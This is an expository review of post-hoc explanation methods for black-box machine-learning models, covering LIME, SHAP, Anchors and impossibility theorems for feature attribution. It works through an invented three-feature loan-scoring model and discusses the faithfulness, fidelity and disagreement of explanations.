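# Post-hoc explanation methods for black-box models: scope, output format, and static versus iterative explanations

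## What a post-hoc explanation is, and three ways to classify one

A post-hoc explanation accounts for the behaviour of a trained machine-learning model, using a procedure separate from the model itself. The model takes in facts about a case (its features) and returns an output, such as a score, a label or a piece of text. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until the outputs fit past data. A large model can have millions or billions of these numbers, too many for a person to trace a case through. People who have to act on the outputs or live with their effects still ask for reasons.

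In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a review of about 350 articles, Vilone and Longo (2020) counted more than 200 that set out to develop new explanation methods. Three properties are enough to classify most of these methods. Scope is the set of cases for which an explanation should hold. Output format is the form in which people receive it, such as weights, a rule, a tree, highlighted words, or sentences. An explanation is static if its recipient gets it once and it doesn't change in response, and iterative if it grows or changes over several rounds of feedback or questions. Many researchers write "interactive" instead of "iterative".

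### Studying a model through its inputs and outputs

We can write the model as a function f that takes a case x and returns f(x). *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) calls such a function a black box when humans cannot understand the reasoning behind it and the output gives no clue to that reasoning. According to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), this can happen because the function is too complicated for anyone to understand or because its owner keeps it secret.

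In both situations an investigator can often still query the model by choosing an input x, submitting it and noting the output f(x). A method that needs only such queries is model-agnostic, meaning that it works on any model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, describe two techniques that these methods use, alone or together. They are changing the inputs and observing how the outputs change, and fitting a simple model to the black box's outputs so that people can read the simple model instead. The simple model is called a surrogate model, and it may imitate the black box over all cases or only near one. Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* breaks the typical procedure into four steps: sample some data, intervene on it, get the model's predictions for the altered data, and aggregate the results.

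Model-specific methods, by contrast, use a model's internal components, so they work only on the kind of model that has those components. For instance, they may identify which images activate a given unit in a neural network.

Guidotti and colleagues ask whether an investigator can query the black box at will or has only a fixed record of past decisions, and whether the investigator knows all the features the model uses. They set both questions aside because the literature had too little on them. But someone whose bank has just rejected their loan application may have a record of only one decision.

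### Models that people can read directly

The alternative to post-hoc explanation is a model that is interpretable by design. Its training algorithm searches only among models that a person can read, such as short decision trees, short rule lists, or weighted sums with few terms.

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on models of this kind, and that post-hoc explanation does harm by keeping black boxes in use. She says complex classifiers are often no more accurate than simple ones on tabular data with meaningful columns. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but according to Rudin, a model with three rules based only on age and number of past crimes predicts equally well. She also argues that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make the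 black box unnecessary, so any useful post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases.

Ribeiro and colleagues argue instead for keeping the explanation separate from the model. Restricting the model makes it less flexible, and they think the vocabulary alone is too large for a short set of rules to handle a task like judging the sentiment of a sentence. A separate explanation can also be more or less detailed. They cite one report in which 41 rules overwhelmed one user, while another patiently worked through 29,050. A company can also replace its model and keep the style of explanation its staff already know.

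The two positions partly overlap. Rudin's best evidence comes from tabular data, while the strongest examples on the other side involve text, images and sound, though Rudin holds that designers can build some interpretability into image models too. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that exact explanations may be legally or ethically required, and that a readable model is preferable where it is just as accurate. No one has a three-rule model that can replace a large language model, so the practical question for those systems is how good the explanations are.

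Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that the label "interpretable" is also only a claim until someone verifies it. Their example is attention, the set of weights that many language models use to combine information from different words. Several researchers had treated attention as inherently interpretable before others questioned whether it shows what drives the output. The technical distinction between interpretable models and post-hoc explanations is also blurry. Molnar notes that multiplying each coefficient in a linear regression by the feature's value and subtracting the average effect gives the same numbers as a well-known model-agnostic method.

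### A loan model with eight possible applicants

A small invented model helps to keep all this concrete. A bank scores loan applications on three yes/no features, each worth 1 for yes and 0 for no: an income of at least 40,000 (I), low debt (D) and a clean credit history (H). The score is

f = 0.10 + 0.25 I + 0.20 D + 0.35 I×H

and the bank approves a loan at 0.5 or more. The last term is the interesting one. A clean history adds 0.35 for applicants with the higher income and nothing at all for the others.

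| Income ≥ 40,000 (I) | Low debt (D) | Clean history (H) | Score f | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | refuse (Anna) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.55 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | approve |

If the eight profiles are equally common, the bank approves three applicants in eight, and the average score is 0.4125. Anna has the income but also high debt and a blemished history. She scores 0.35, and the bank refuses her.

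This model is readable to anyone who can see its formula. It is a black box only if we suppose that the bank keeps the formula secret and just answers queries. Because the model is so small, anyone can check an explanation against the actual formula, which people cannot do with a real black box.

An explanation produced by Molnar's four steps can lose information about individual applicants. To measure how much credit history matters, we can flip H in all eight profiles, query the model again, and average the size of the change in score. The four higher-income scores change by 0.35 and the other four don't change, so the average is 0.175. That average is a correct summary of the model, but no applicant's score changes by 0.175.

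### Three people at the bank, and the explanations they need

*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) also uses lending as the setting for its classification. The IBM Research team had built an open-source toolkit of eight explanation methods. To help people choose one, they arranged the methods in a small decision tree with a question at each fork.

Arya and colleagues' decision tree first separates static explanations from interactive ones. A static explanation doesn't change in response to feedback from its consumer, while an interactive explanation lets consumers drill down or ask for other types of explanation until they are satisfied. The tree then separates explanations of the data from explanations of the model, and divides the latter by scope. A local explanation covers a single prediction, and a global explanation describes the behaviour of the entire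 model. (Molnar points out that applying a global method to part of the data gives a regional explanation, which falls between the two.) The tree next divides explanations by how they are produced. The model may be directly interpretable, an auxiliary method may explain it post hoc, or, for local explanations only, the model may produce its own reasons along with its outputs. Post-hoc local explanations consist of either similar cases or features, and post-hoc global ones consist of either a surrogate or a visualization of some part of the model.

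Arya and colleagues then use the tree to choose explanations for three people. A loan officer wants to validate the model's recommendation to approve an applicant named Alice. The officer needs one explanation about one person from a model that already exists, so the route is static, model, local, post-hoc, and finally similar cases. It leads to an algorithm that selects representative examples from the data, so that the officer can see other applicants like Alice who also got their loans. If the training data include reasons written by past loan officers, there is another route. A model can learn to return both a decision and a reason in the officers' own language. This model would be self-explaining, so it wouldn't need a post-hoc step.

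Bob, a rejected applicant, wants to know why the model turned him down and what he could change. He makes the same choices as the officer until the last one, where he chooses an explanation based on features. The resulting method finds a minimal set of features sufficient for the current outcome, along with what must be absent for that outcome to hold. The method is post-hoc but not model-agnostic. In the toolkit, it belongs to a class that generally needs access to model internals such as the loss function, which measures the error that training minimizes, so Bob's bank could run it but Bob could not.

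The third person is a bank executive who cares less about individual applicants than about whether the model generally relies on sensible factors. The executive needs a static, global, post-hoc surrogate. One way to build it is to use the complex model to reweight the training data, then retrain a simple model on the reweighted data. Another is to train a short set of rules directly on the complex model's predictions. For the loan model above, a very crude surrogate might be "approve if income is at least 40,000".

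All three people take the static branch. The officer does so because one explanation is enough, which seems fair. A static explanation is less obviously right for Bob, whose second question may depend on the answer to his first. If Anna were in his place, she might learn that low debt would have brought her to 0.55, reply that she cannot pay off her debt this year, and ask what else would be enough. A static explanation could not answer that follow-up. The availability of methods probably also influenced the choice of branch, since Arya and colleagues say that their toolkit focused on static explanations, like much of the literature at the time.

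The number of interactive explanation methods has grown slowly. *ReasonX* (2026) still reports that few methods are interactive, although researchers acknowledge interactivity as a key property. Counting them is difficult partly because definitions differ. *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation interactive when a user's actions can change which model or explanation the system shows, compares or tests, so a menu for switching between charts would qualify. Vilone and Longo list a much stricter notion, under which the system has to reason about earlier utterances to interpret and answer follow-up questions. Systems that hold a real dialogue meet both definitions, but a dashboard meets only the first.

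### Output format as a dimension of its own

The tree of Arya and colleagues puts feature attributions and counterfactual explanations on the same leaf (static, model, local, post-hoc, features), although they give the user very different things. A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its share in an output, so Anna would receive a list of three numbers. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Anna would learn that low debt would have got her the loan, which is something like a piece of advice.

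Vilone and Longo made the form of the explanation a separate dimension, next to scope, the stage at which the method works, the type of problem and the type of input data. They distinguish five formats:

- Numerical explanations consist of single values, vectors or tables of numbers. One method measures how sensitive the class "zebra" is to the presence of stripes in a picture.
- Rules have an if-then form, for example one that predicts a salary above 50,000 for people in the USA aged 29 to 37.
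- Textual explanations are statements in natural language, such as a sentence that identifies a blackbird by its white eye and long pointy beak.
- Visual explanations include heat-maps, which colour the parts of an image or the words of a text that most influenced the output.
- Mixed explanations combine several of these.

Vilone and Longo call the mixed format the most powerful, but that is a judgement about what explanations can express. Only experiments can show whether people do better with more formats at once.

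A 2025 review, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Interpretation of Food Models*, still sorts its methods by the same five formats. One weakness of this scheme is that the same content can take several forms. Anna's three weights are numerical as a list and visual as a bar chart, and a program could turn them into a sentence. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by sorting explanations by content, into types that include feature importance, rules, typical examples and counterfactuals. In practice, one has to track both format and content, because if people do better with a sentence than with a chart, the sentence may have contained something that the chart left out.

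### Four standards for judging an explanation

An explanation of any scope or format can be good in one respect and bad in another. Four terms describe most of these respects, but researchers use them inconsistently. For example, Jacovi and Goldberg list about ten names, including fidelity, that have been used for faithfulness or something close to it.

**Fidelity** is the share of cases on which a surrogate or rule gives the same output as the black box. For a surrogate g and n cases,

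fidelity = (number of cases with g(x) = f(x)) / n

This is the ordinary formula for accuracy, with the black box's outputs in place of the true answers, as Guidotti and colleagues explain. A surrogate can therefore have high fidelity to a model that is itself often wrong. The executive's crude rule, "approve if income is at least 40,000", matches the loan model on seven of eight profiles, a fidelity of 87.5%. The exception is Anna's profile. Rudin's complaint about surrogates that are right 90% of the time applies here, because a high average doesn't help the people whose cases the surrogate gets wrong.

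**Faithfulness** is how far an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. High fidelity doesn't guarantee it. Suppose everybody with the higher income lives north of the river and nobody else does. The rule "approve applicants from the north side" then also matches the loan model on seven of the eight profiles, although the model never receives an address. Rudin gives the real-world example of models that predict re-arrest. These typically use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate built on race could mimic such a model fairly well and still give an entirely false account of how it works.

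Faithfulness is also the hardest of the four to measure, because nobody can observe a model's true reasons directly. Researchers use indirect tests, such as deleting the supposedly important features and checking whether the output changes. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reports that for language models the result can depend on the test, and that tuning an explanation method to do well on one measure doesn't reliably improve it on others. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will ever be strictly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They recommend asking how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

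**Plausibility** is how convincing an explanation seems to people, whether or not it is faithful. If the bank told Anna that it refused her because she had changed jobs too often, she might well believe it, even though the loan model has no such feature. Asking people to rate explanations measures only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. They also suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and imagine a judge who mistakes one for the model's real reasoning. One danger is over-reliance, or following a model's advice when it is wrong.

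**Simulatability** is how well a person who has an explanation can predict the model's outputs on new cases. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) distinguishes two tests of it. In forward simulation, people study some cases with explanations and then predict the outputs for new ones. In counterfactual simulation, they see one case with its output and explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of that case. In a counterfactual test using Anna's file, someone who has learned that a clean history adds 0.35 for higher-income applicants could work out that Anna would score 0.70 and get the loan if her history were clean.

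An explanation can be faithful and still fail this test completely. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the extreme example of a printout of all the model's internal weights. The printout is perfectly faithful, because it is the model, but hardly anyone could use it to predict a single output.

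## Explaining one decision with feature weights

LIME and SHAP are two popular model-agnostic methods for producing feature attributions. They define a feature's share in the output differently, so Anna, whom the bank refused with a score of 0.35, would get different numbers from each. To use either set of numbers, she would need to know how that method defines a feature's share.

### LIME fits a simple model near one case

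LIME is short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it on the idea that a function too complicated to describe as a whole may still be close to a straight line near any one case. LIME finds that line using only queries:

1. Describe the case x as a list x′ of yes/no components that a person can read. For a loan these can be the features themselves. For a photograph they are patches of similar pixels, and for a text they are words.
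2. Make many altered copies of the case by keeping a random selection of components and switching off the rest. In Anna's case this means changing some of her features.
3. Query the black box on each altered copy z and record f(z).
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²). D is a distance, and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows.
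5. Fit a weighted sum of at most K components to the recorded outputs, so that closer copies count for more. The coefficients of this sum are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimizes

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g matches f near x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For linear explanations,

L = Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

with the sum running over the altered copies. Ω is zero for up to K non-zero coefficients and infinite beyond that. Nobody can solve this exactly in reasonable time, so LIME first picks K components with the lasso, a kind of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares. The cost depends on the number of copies and the speed of the black box. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain one output of a random forest (a model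 that combines many decision trees, here 1,000), but about ten minutes for an image network.

For Anna, four queries are enough to see what happens. Her own profile scores 0.35. With the lower income she would score 0.10, with low debt 0.55, and with a clean history 0.70. A linear function with an intercept and three weights passes through all four points:

g = 0.10 + 0.25 I + 0.20 D + 0.35 H

History has the largest weight. Each weight is exactly how much Anna's score would change if that one feature changed, so the weights are a good explanation for someone who can change one feature. But g is inaccurate for applicants who are less like Anna. For an applicant with a lower income, high debt and a clean history, g gives 0.45, while the bank's model gives 0.10.

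### The size of the neighbourhood

If we instead fit the line to all eight profiles, weighted equally, the feature weights become 0.425 for income, 0.20 for debt and 0.175 for history, so history drops from first place to last. The fit gives history its average effect over all applicants and assigns the rest of the interaction to income. The new line gives Anna 0.4375 instead of 0.35.

LIME's kernel moves between these two answers. Let D² be the number of features in which a profile differs from Anna's, and let a = exp(−1/σ²), the weight of a profile one change away. With no penalty for complexity, the fit to the eight profiles works out as

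- income: 0.25 + 0.35 a/(1 + a)
- debt: 0.20
- history: 0.35/(1 + a)

A very narrow kernel (a close to 0) gives the first set of weights, and a flat one (a = 1) gives the second. Income's weight overtakes history's at a = 1/6, or a σ of about 0.75. Neither Anna's file nor the bank's formula makes one value of σ correct. A narrow kernel suits her if she wants to know what one change would do, but then LIME has to stay very close to her profile.

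This also happens with real models. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel et al. (2022) explained a random forest trained on wine data. LIME's software uses a width of 0.75 with no stated justification. Raising it to 100 changed the order of the features, and lowering it to 0.1 made every weight zero. At a width that small, nearly all the altered copies get almost no weight, so the regression has hardly anything to learn from.

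One partial check is to report how well the line fits, which the weights alone don't show. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend this, and Patel (2026) did it in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* for a random forest that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel measured fit with R², the share of the variation in the forest's outputs that the line reproduces, with closer copies counting for more. The median R² over 120 people was 0.545, and a fifth of the explanations fell below 0.5.

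A good fit also can't make up for a poor choice of components. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. Switching patches of the picture on and off would never reveal that the model reacts to the tone of the whole image.

### Shapley values divide up the distance from the average

SHAP defines feature weights differently, using the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. The Shapley value, proposed in 1953, is a rule for dividing a payoff among the players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017) based SHAP on this rule in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and a few earlier explanation methods had also used it. In SHAP, the players are the features and the payoff is the model's output.

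Let v(S) be the average output when we fix only the features in the set S at the applicant's own values. Adding feature i to the set changes this average by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The size of the change usually depends on which features came before, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S of features that leave out i, and M is the number of features. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

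Anna has eight such averages, if we treat the eight profiles as equally common:

| Features fixed at Anna's values | Average score v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0.4125 |
| income | 0.625 |
| debt | 0.3125 |
| history | 0.325 |
| income and debt | 0.525 |
| income and history | 0.45 |
| debt and history | 0.225 |
| all three | 0.35 |

Fixing Anna's history lowers the average score by 0.0875 if her income is not yet fixed, and by 0.175 if it is. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so the value for history is the mean of the two, −0.131. Fixing her income raises the average by 0.2125 if done before history and by 0.125 if done after, so its value is +0.169. Fixing her debt lowers the average by 0.100 in every order. The three values sum to −0.0625, which is Anna's score of 0.35 minus the mean score of 0.4125.

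With a clean history, Anna would score 0.70 and get the loan. That is a gain of 0.35, which LIME's narrow fit gave correctly. Her Shapley value for history is −0.131, so she might expect a clean history to add only 0.131, leaving her at about 0.48 and still refused. The Shapley value is smaller in size because it compares her with an average applicant, and many applicants have lower incomes, at which history makes no difference.

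The main argument for Shapley values is a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee require three properties of explanations that add up one number per feature. Local accuracy means that the numbers plus a base value sum to the model's output. Missingness means that an absent feature gets zero. Consistency means that a feature's number doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of other features. Only Shapley values have all three properties, and LIME with its usual weights breaks local accuracy, consistency or both. But as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, the theorem takes v as given, so people still have to choose it.

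### What stands in for a missing feature

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so to compute v(S), SHAP fills the gaps with values from a background dataset, runs the model on each filled-in row, and averages the outputs. The choice of background strongly affects the result. If the bank used only its three approved profiles as background, the average to explain would be 0.717, and Anna's values would be 0 for income, −0.133 for debt and −0.233 for history. Income gets 0 because Anna and all three approved applicants have the same value for it. Both sets of values are correct. The first compares Anna with all applicants and the second with approved ones, which is probably the comparison a refused applicant has in mind.

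*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) treats the background as part of the quantity that SHAP estimates. Compressing a large background into a few cluster centres, a common way to reduce the number of queries, changes that quantity as well as the precision of the estimate. Patel avoided cluster centres because his data stored occupations as code numbers, and averaging those numbers doesn't produce a meaningful occupation.

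A second choice concerns correlated features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) distinguishes two definitions of v. The interventional version fills in the unknown features from the background regardless of what we know about the applicant. The observational version, which other papers call conditional, averages only over cases that match what we know. Suppose, as in the previous section, that everyone with the higher income lives north of the river and nobody else does. We now add address as a fourth feature, although the model never uses it. The interventional Shapley value for address is zero. Under the observational version, Anna's address is as informative as her income, so each gets +0.092, and the value for history changes to −0.146.

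*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that some researchers want to give credit to unused features because they are looking for indirect influence. Someone investigating whether a score tracks race through other features might therefore choose the observational version. Anyone who wants to know what the model computes needs the interventional version.

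The interventional version also has a drawback, which LIME shares. Mixing one person's values with another's produces unrealistic combinations, such as an 18-year-old with a doctorate and a widow's pension. *RelShap* (2026) calls the meaning of such replacements ambiguous. The explanation still uses the black box's predictions for these combinations, although the training data gave no basis for them. Someone can even build a biased model whose LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless.

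### Estimating Shapley values with fewer queries

An exact calculation needs v for all 2^M sets of features. That is 8 sets for Anna and more than a billion for a model with 30 features. Lundberg and Lee found a shortcut called Kernel SHAP, which turns the problem into a regression much like LIME's. Each set S gets the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The fitted line also has to match v exactly for the empty set and the full set. If the regression covers every set, its coefficients are the Shapley values, and if it covers a sample, they are estimates. The weights are highest for very small and very large sets. So a row in which nearly everything comes from the background counts as much as a row that is nearly all Anna, and the "local" in LIME's sense is gone.

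Most recent work on reducing computation concerns which sets to query. Practitioners had long known that querying each sampled set together with its complement, the set of all the other features, improves the estimates. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) proved why. Shapley values depend only on the differences v(S) − v(complement of S), and pairing lets the regression separate these differences from everything that doesn't affect the Shapley values. Anna's eight averages form four such pairs, and the four differences determine all three of her Shapley values.

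The OddSHAP estimator had the best average rank among eleven estimators across eight tasks, at about 100 queries per feature. On health survey data with 79 features, its mean squared error was about a tenth that of LeverageSHAP, a refined version of Kernel SHAP. *PolySHAP* (2026) also improves on Kernel SHAP by adding terms for combinations of features to the regression.

*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses earlier results to choose which pair of sets to query next. Choosing takes computing time, so it is worthwhile only when queries are slow. In the paper's experiments, the method beat fixed schemes at equal total time once a single query took a tenth of a second and a few thousand queries were enough. These methods all bring the estimate closer to the true Shapley value for a given background, which helps only if the user needed that value.

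### Different runs and different methods

LIME and Kernel SHAP both draw random samples, so a second run on the same case gives different numbers. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) had already pointed out this uncertainty in LIME. Patel measured it for both methods on his 120 people. When he changed only the random seed, the weight of age, as a share of all the weights, moved about five times as much under LIME as under Kernel SHAP. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LIME, which got 5,000 model evaluations per explanation, while Kernel SHAP got 1,500 feature sets with 40 background rows each. With both methods, the top three features were usually the same in every run.

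Patel then replaced each person's age with the middle of an age band before passing it to the unchanged forest. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. But depending on the bands, between 45% and 94% of people kept their predicted class while their SHAP value for age changed by more than it would in 95% of reruns. SHAP was working correctly, since the forest was receiving a different age. But a bank that checked only whether its decisions stayed the same would miss the change in the reasons it gave. The order of the features barely changed, so a short list of top features is safer to report than their exact SHAP values.

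Disagreement between methods is more serious, because taking more samples doesn't remove it. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same output, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They minded when the methods picked different top features, ordered them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP use different units. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

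Krishna and colleagues developed six measures from these complaints and used them to compare LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods, which need access to the model's internals. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS re-arrest data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the seven features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. For news articles, most pairs put the same feature in the same position for fewer than a tenth of the top features. For images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when both worked with patches (a rank correlation of 0.90), but two gradient methods that worked with single pixels showed almost no agreement (0.001).

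In a second study, the team showed researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in two thirds of the conflicts that involved it. But in 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted they didn't know what to do.

Anna's weights differ because income and history interact, and each method divides up the interaction differently. Interactions may also explain many of the other conflicts. *GRANITE* (2026) names two main sources of disagreement: interactions and the treatment of correlated features, as in the river example. It divides the data into regions where these effects are small, so that methods agree within each region. *XALIGN* (2026) uses disagreement as a warning sign and shows analysts where LIME and two versions of SHAP diverge. Agreement between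 methods is some evidence that a result does not depend on one technique, but methods that share a flaw, such as using unrealistic inputs, can agree on a wrong result.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A user who sees only the attributions for one case may want to infer how the model treats similar cases, for example whether the score would rise or fall if income were slightly higher. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of methods cannot guarantee an answer better than a guess.

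The family consists of methods that are complete and linear. Complete means the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and its average over the background. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, one of the gradient methods in the disagreement study. LIME is not complete, so the theorems don't cover it.

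"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" treats the user's problem as a statistical test between two kinds of model, such as those whose output rises with a feature near x and those whose output falls. The test's success rate for each kind is measured on the model of that kind that it identifies least reliably. Tossing a coin gives two rates that sum to 1. The main theorem is that no test based only on complete and linear attributions can get a higher sum.

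The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values around x (many separate values would also do), and some of the background data lie outside the small neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough that any behaviour inside the neighbourhood can go with a variety of simple, piecewise linear behaviours outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

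The proof works because a model's behaviour near x does not determine its behaviour elsewhere. It starts with two models, one that rises near x and one that falls. It then changes each model far from x, where there is also background data, until averaging over the background gives both models the same attribution. A user who sees only that attribution cannot tell the two models apart.

A model with income as its only feature shows the problem. Suppose the score rises with income up to 50,000 and then falls slowly. The average score is 0.40, and an applicant who earns 60,000 scores 0.70. Completeness requires income's attribution to be +0.30, but earning more would lower this applicant's score. The theorem does not cover Anna's case, because each of her features takes only two values.

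The theorem is about the worst model in a class, and trained models may be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues address this possibility with a proof and an experiment. For a very simple family of curves with one random coefficient, they prove that the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time on average, under a mild condition on the background. They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then tested whether attributions could be used to determine which direction to move a feature, or whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all cases. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

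If the model is linear, all of these methods recover its behaviour. The gradient is reliable for extremely small changes. Anyone who can query the model can also test a change directly. For models whose output cannot change too steeply, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to check ten features for a meaningful effect, with no false alarms and over 90% of real effects found. Anna needs only one query to learn what result she would get with low debt.

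Attributions can also help answer other questions. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) tested whether removing the top-ranked features disturbs a model's predictions, which is closer to what Shapley values measure. Averaged over six models, removing the top five features moved the predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points for SHAP and 16.3 for LIME, compared with 4.7 for five random features. So the rankings found features that these models depended on, although this result doesn't show which way to change them.

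In later theoretical work, *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) builds attributions without requiring completeness, which it considers too restrictive. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate negative result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and shows that scoring whole groups can succeed where scoring single features fails. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable (the same from one model to another) and complete at once. It proposes combining attributions from several models, but this is of little use to an applicant assessed by the bank's single model.

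### Language models behind an interface

Companies often sell access to a large language model without revealing its internals. Users can only send text and get text back, so they have to rely on explanation methods that work by queries. LIME and SHAP are harder to apply here than at Anna's bank because the model's output isn't a number. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) describes existing attribution methods as much better suited to tabular prediction than to open-ended text.

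One way around this is to explain a number computed from the text. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) relates the model's performance on a task to the parts of the prompt. For free text, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) sends each altered prompt to the model and scores how much of the original sentence's content the new answer preserves.

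There is no agreement on how to compute that score. A common method turns both texts into lists of numbers called embeddings and measures their similarity. The sentence-level paper rejects this method because an embedding compresses a whole passage and blurs the contributions of its parts, but *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for its text generation experiments. Like LIME's width or SHAP's background, the choice of score can change the weights while the model stays the same.

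LIME explanations can also be expensive. Liu and colleagues assume 1,000 altered prompts for each one, so explaining 50 examples takes 50,000 queries, which would cost more than $100 with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) adds that the answers are noisy, since a small change in a prompt can produce very different text. Its method queries the closed model only once, then uses a smaller open model to calculate how probable that fixed answer is under each altered prompt. This removes most of the cost and noise, but the probabilities come from the smaller model, not the closed one.

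Liu and colleagues also use a cheap model in place of the expensive one to produce explanations, and they add two checks. Before using the cheap model for a task, they test on up to 50 sample cases whether its explanations reach at least 90% of the fidelity of explanations made with the expensive model. Then, for each new case, they use the cheap model only if both models give the same output. In experiments with 12 language models, explanations made with the cheap model achieved over 90% fidelity at about 11% of the cost.

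The check on each case is weaker than the check on the task. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that models with the same predictions can have different SHAP attributions. The check on the task covers this risk only on average, so a user with a single explanation cannot be sure it describes the model they are paying for.

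## Explaining one decision with a rule or a changed case

The weights from LIME's narrow fit around Anna give wrong scores for lower-income applicants with a clean history, but she couldn't tell this from the weights. An if-then rule has conditions that specify which applicants it covers. A counterfactual explanation applies only to Anna and shows her a changed version of her file that the bank would have approved.

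### Anchors finds conditions that hold the decision fixed

An anchor is a rule whose conditions keep the model's decision nearly fixed, whatever values the other features take. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who also created LIME, described an early version of the idea in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) and later developed it into a method called Anchors. Two quantities describe a rule A for a case x:

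precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A )

coverage(A) = P( z satisfies A )

Here f gives the decision, not the score, and z is a randomly drawn case. Precision is the share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same decision as x, and coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy the rule.

Anchors aims for the largest coverage among rules that are precise enough. Nobody can measure precision exactly on a real black box, so *MAnchors* (2025) defines "precise enough" as a probability: the precision must reach a threshold τ with probability at least 1 − δ. The default τ is 0.95. If the eight loan profiles are equally common, these are some of the candidate rules for Anna's refusal:

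| Conditions for "refuse" | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| none | 62.5% | 100% |
| income of at least 40,000 | 25% | 50% |
| high debt | 75% | 50% |
| no clean history | 75% | 50% |
| high debt and no clean history | 100% | 25% |
| all three of Anna's features | 100% | 12.5% |

The search starts with no conditions and adds one at a time, choosing the one that gives the highest precision. High debt and the blemished history each give 75% on their own. Whichever is added first, adding the other raises precision to 100%, so Anna's explanation is "high debt and no clean history: refuse". Adding her income would halve the coverage without improving precision.

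With a real model, the software runs the model on randomly altered copies of the case, as LIME does, but keeps the rule's conditions fixed and counts how often the decision stays the same. The 2016 version uses Hoeffding bounds to decide when one condition is better than all the others. These bounds give a limit on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. The later version uses the KL-LUCB algorithm to find precise candidate rules without testing every possible rule.

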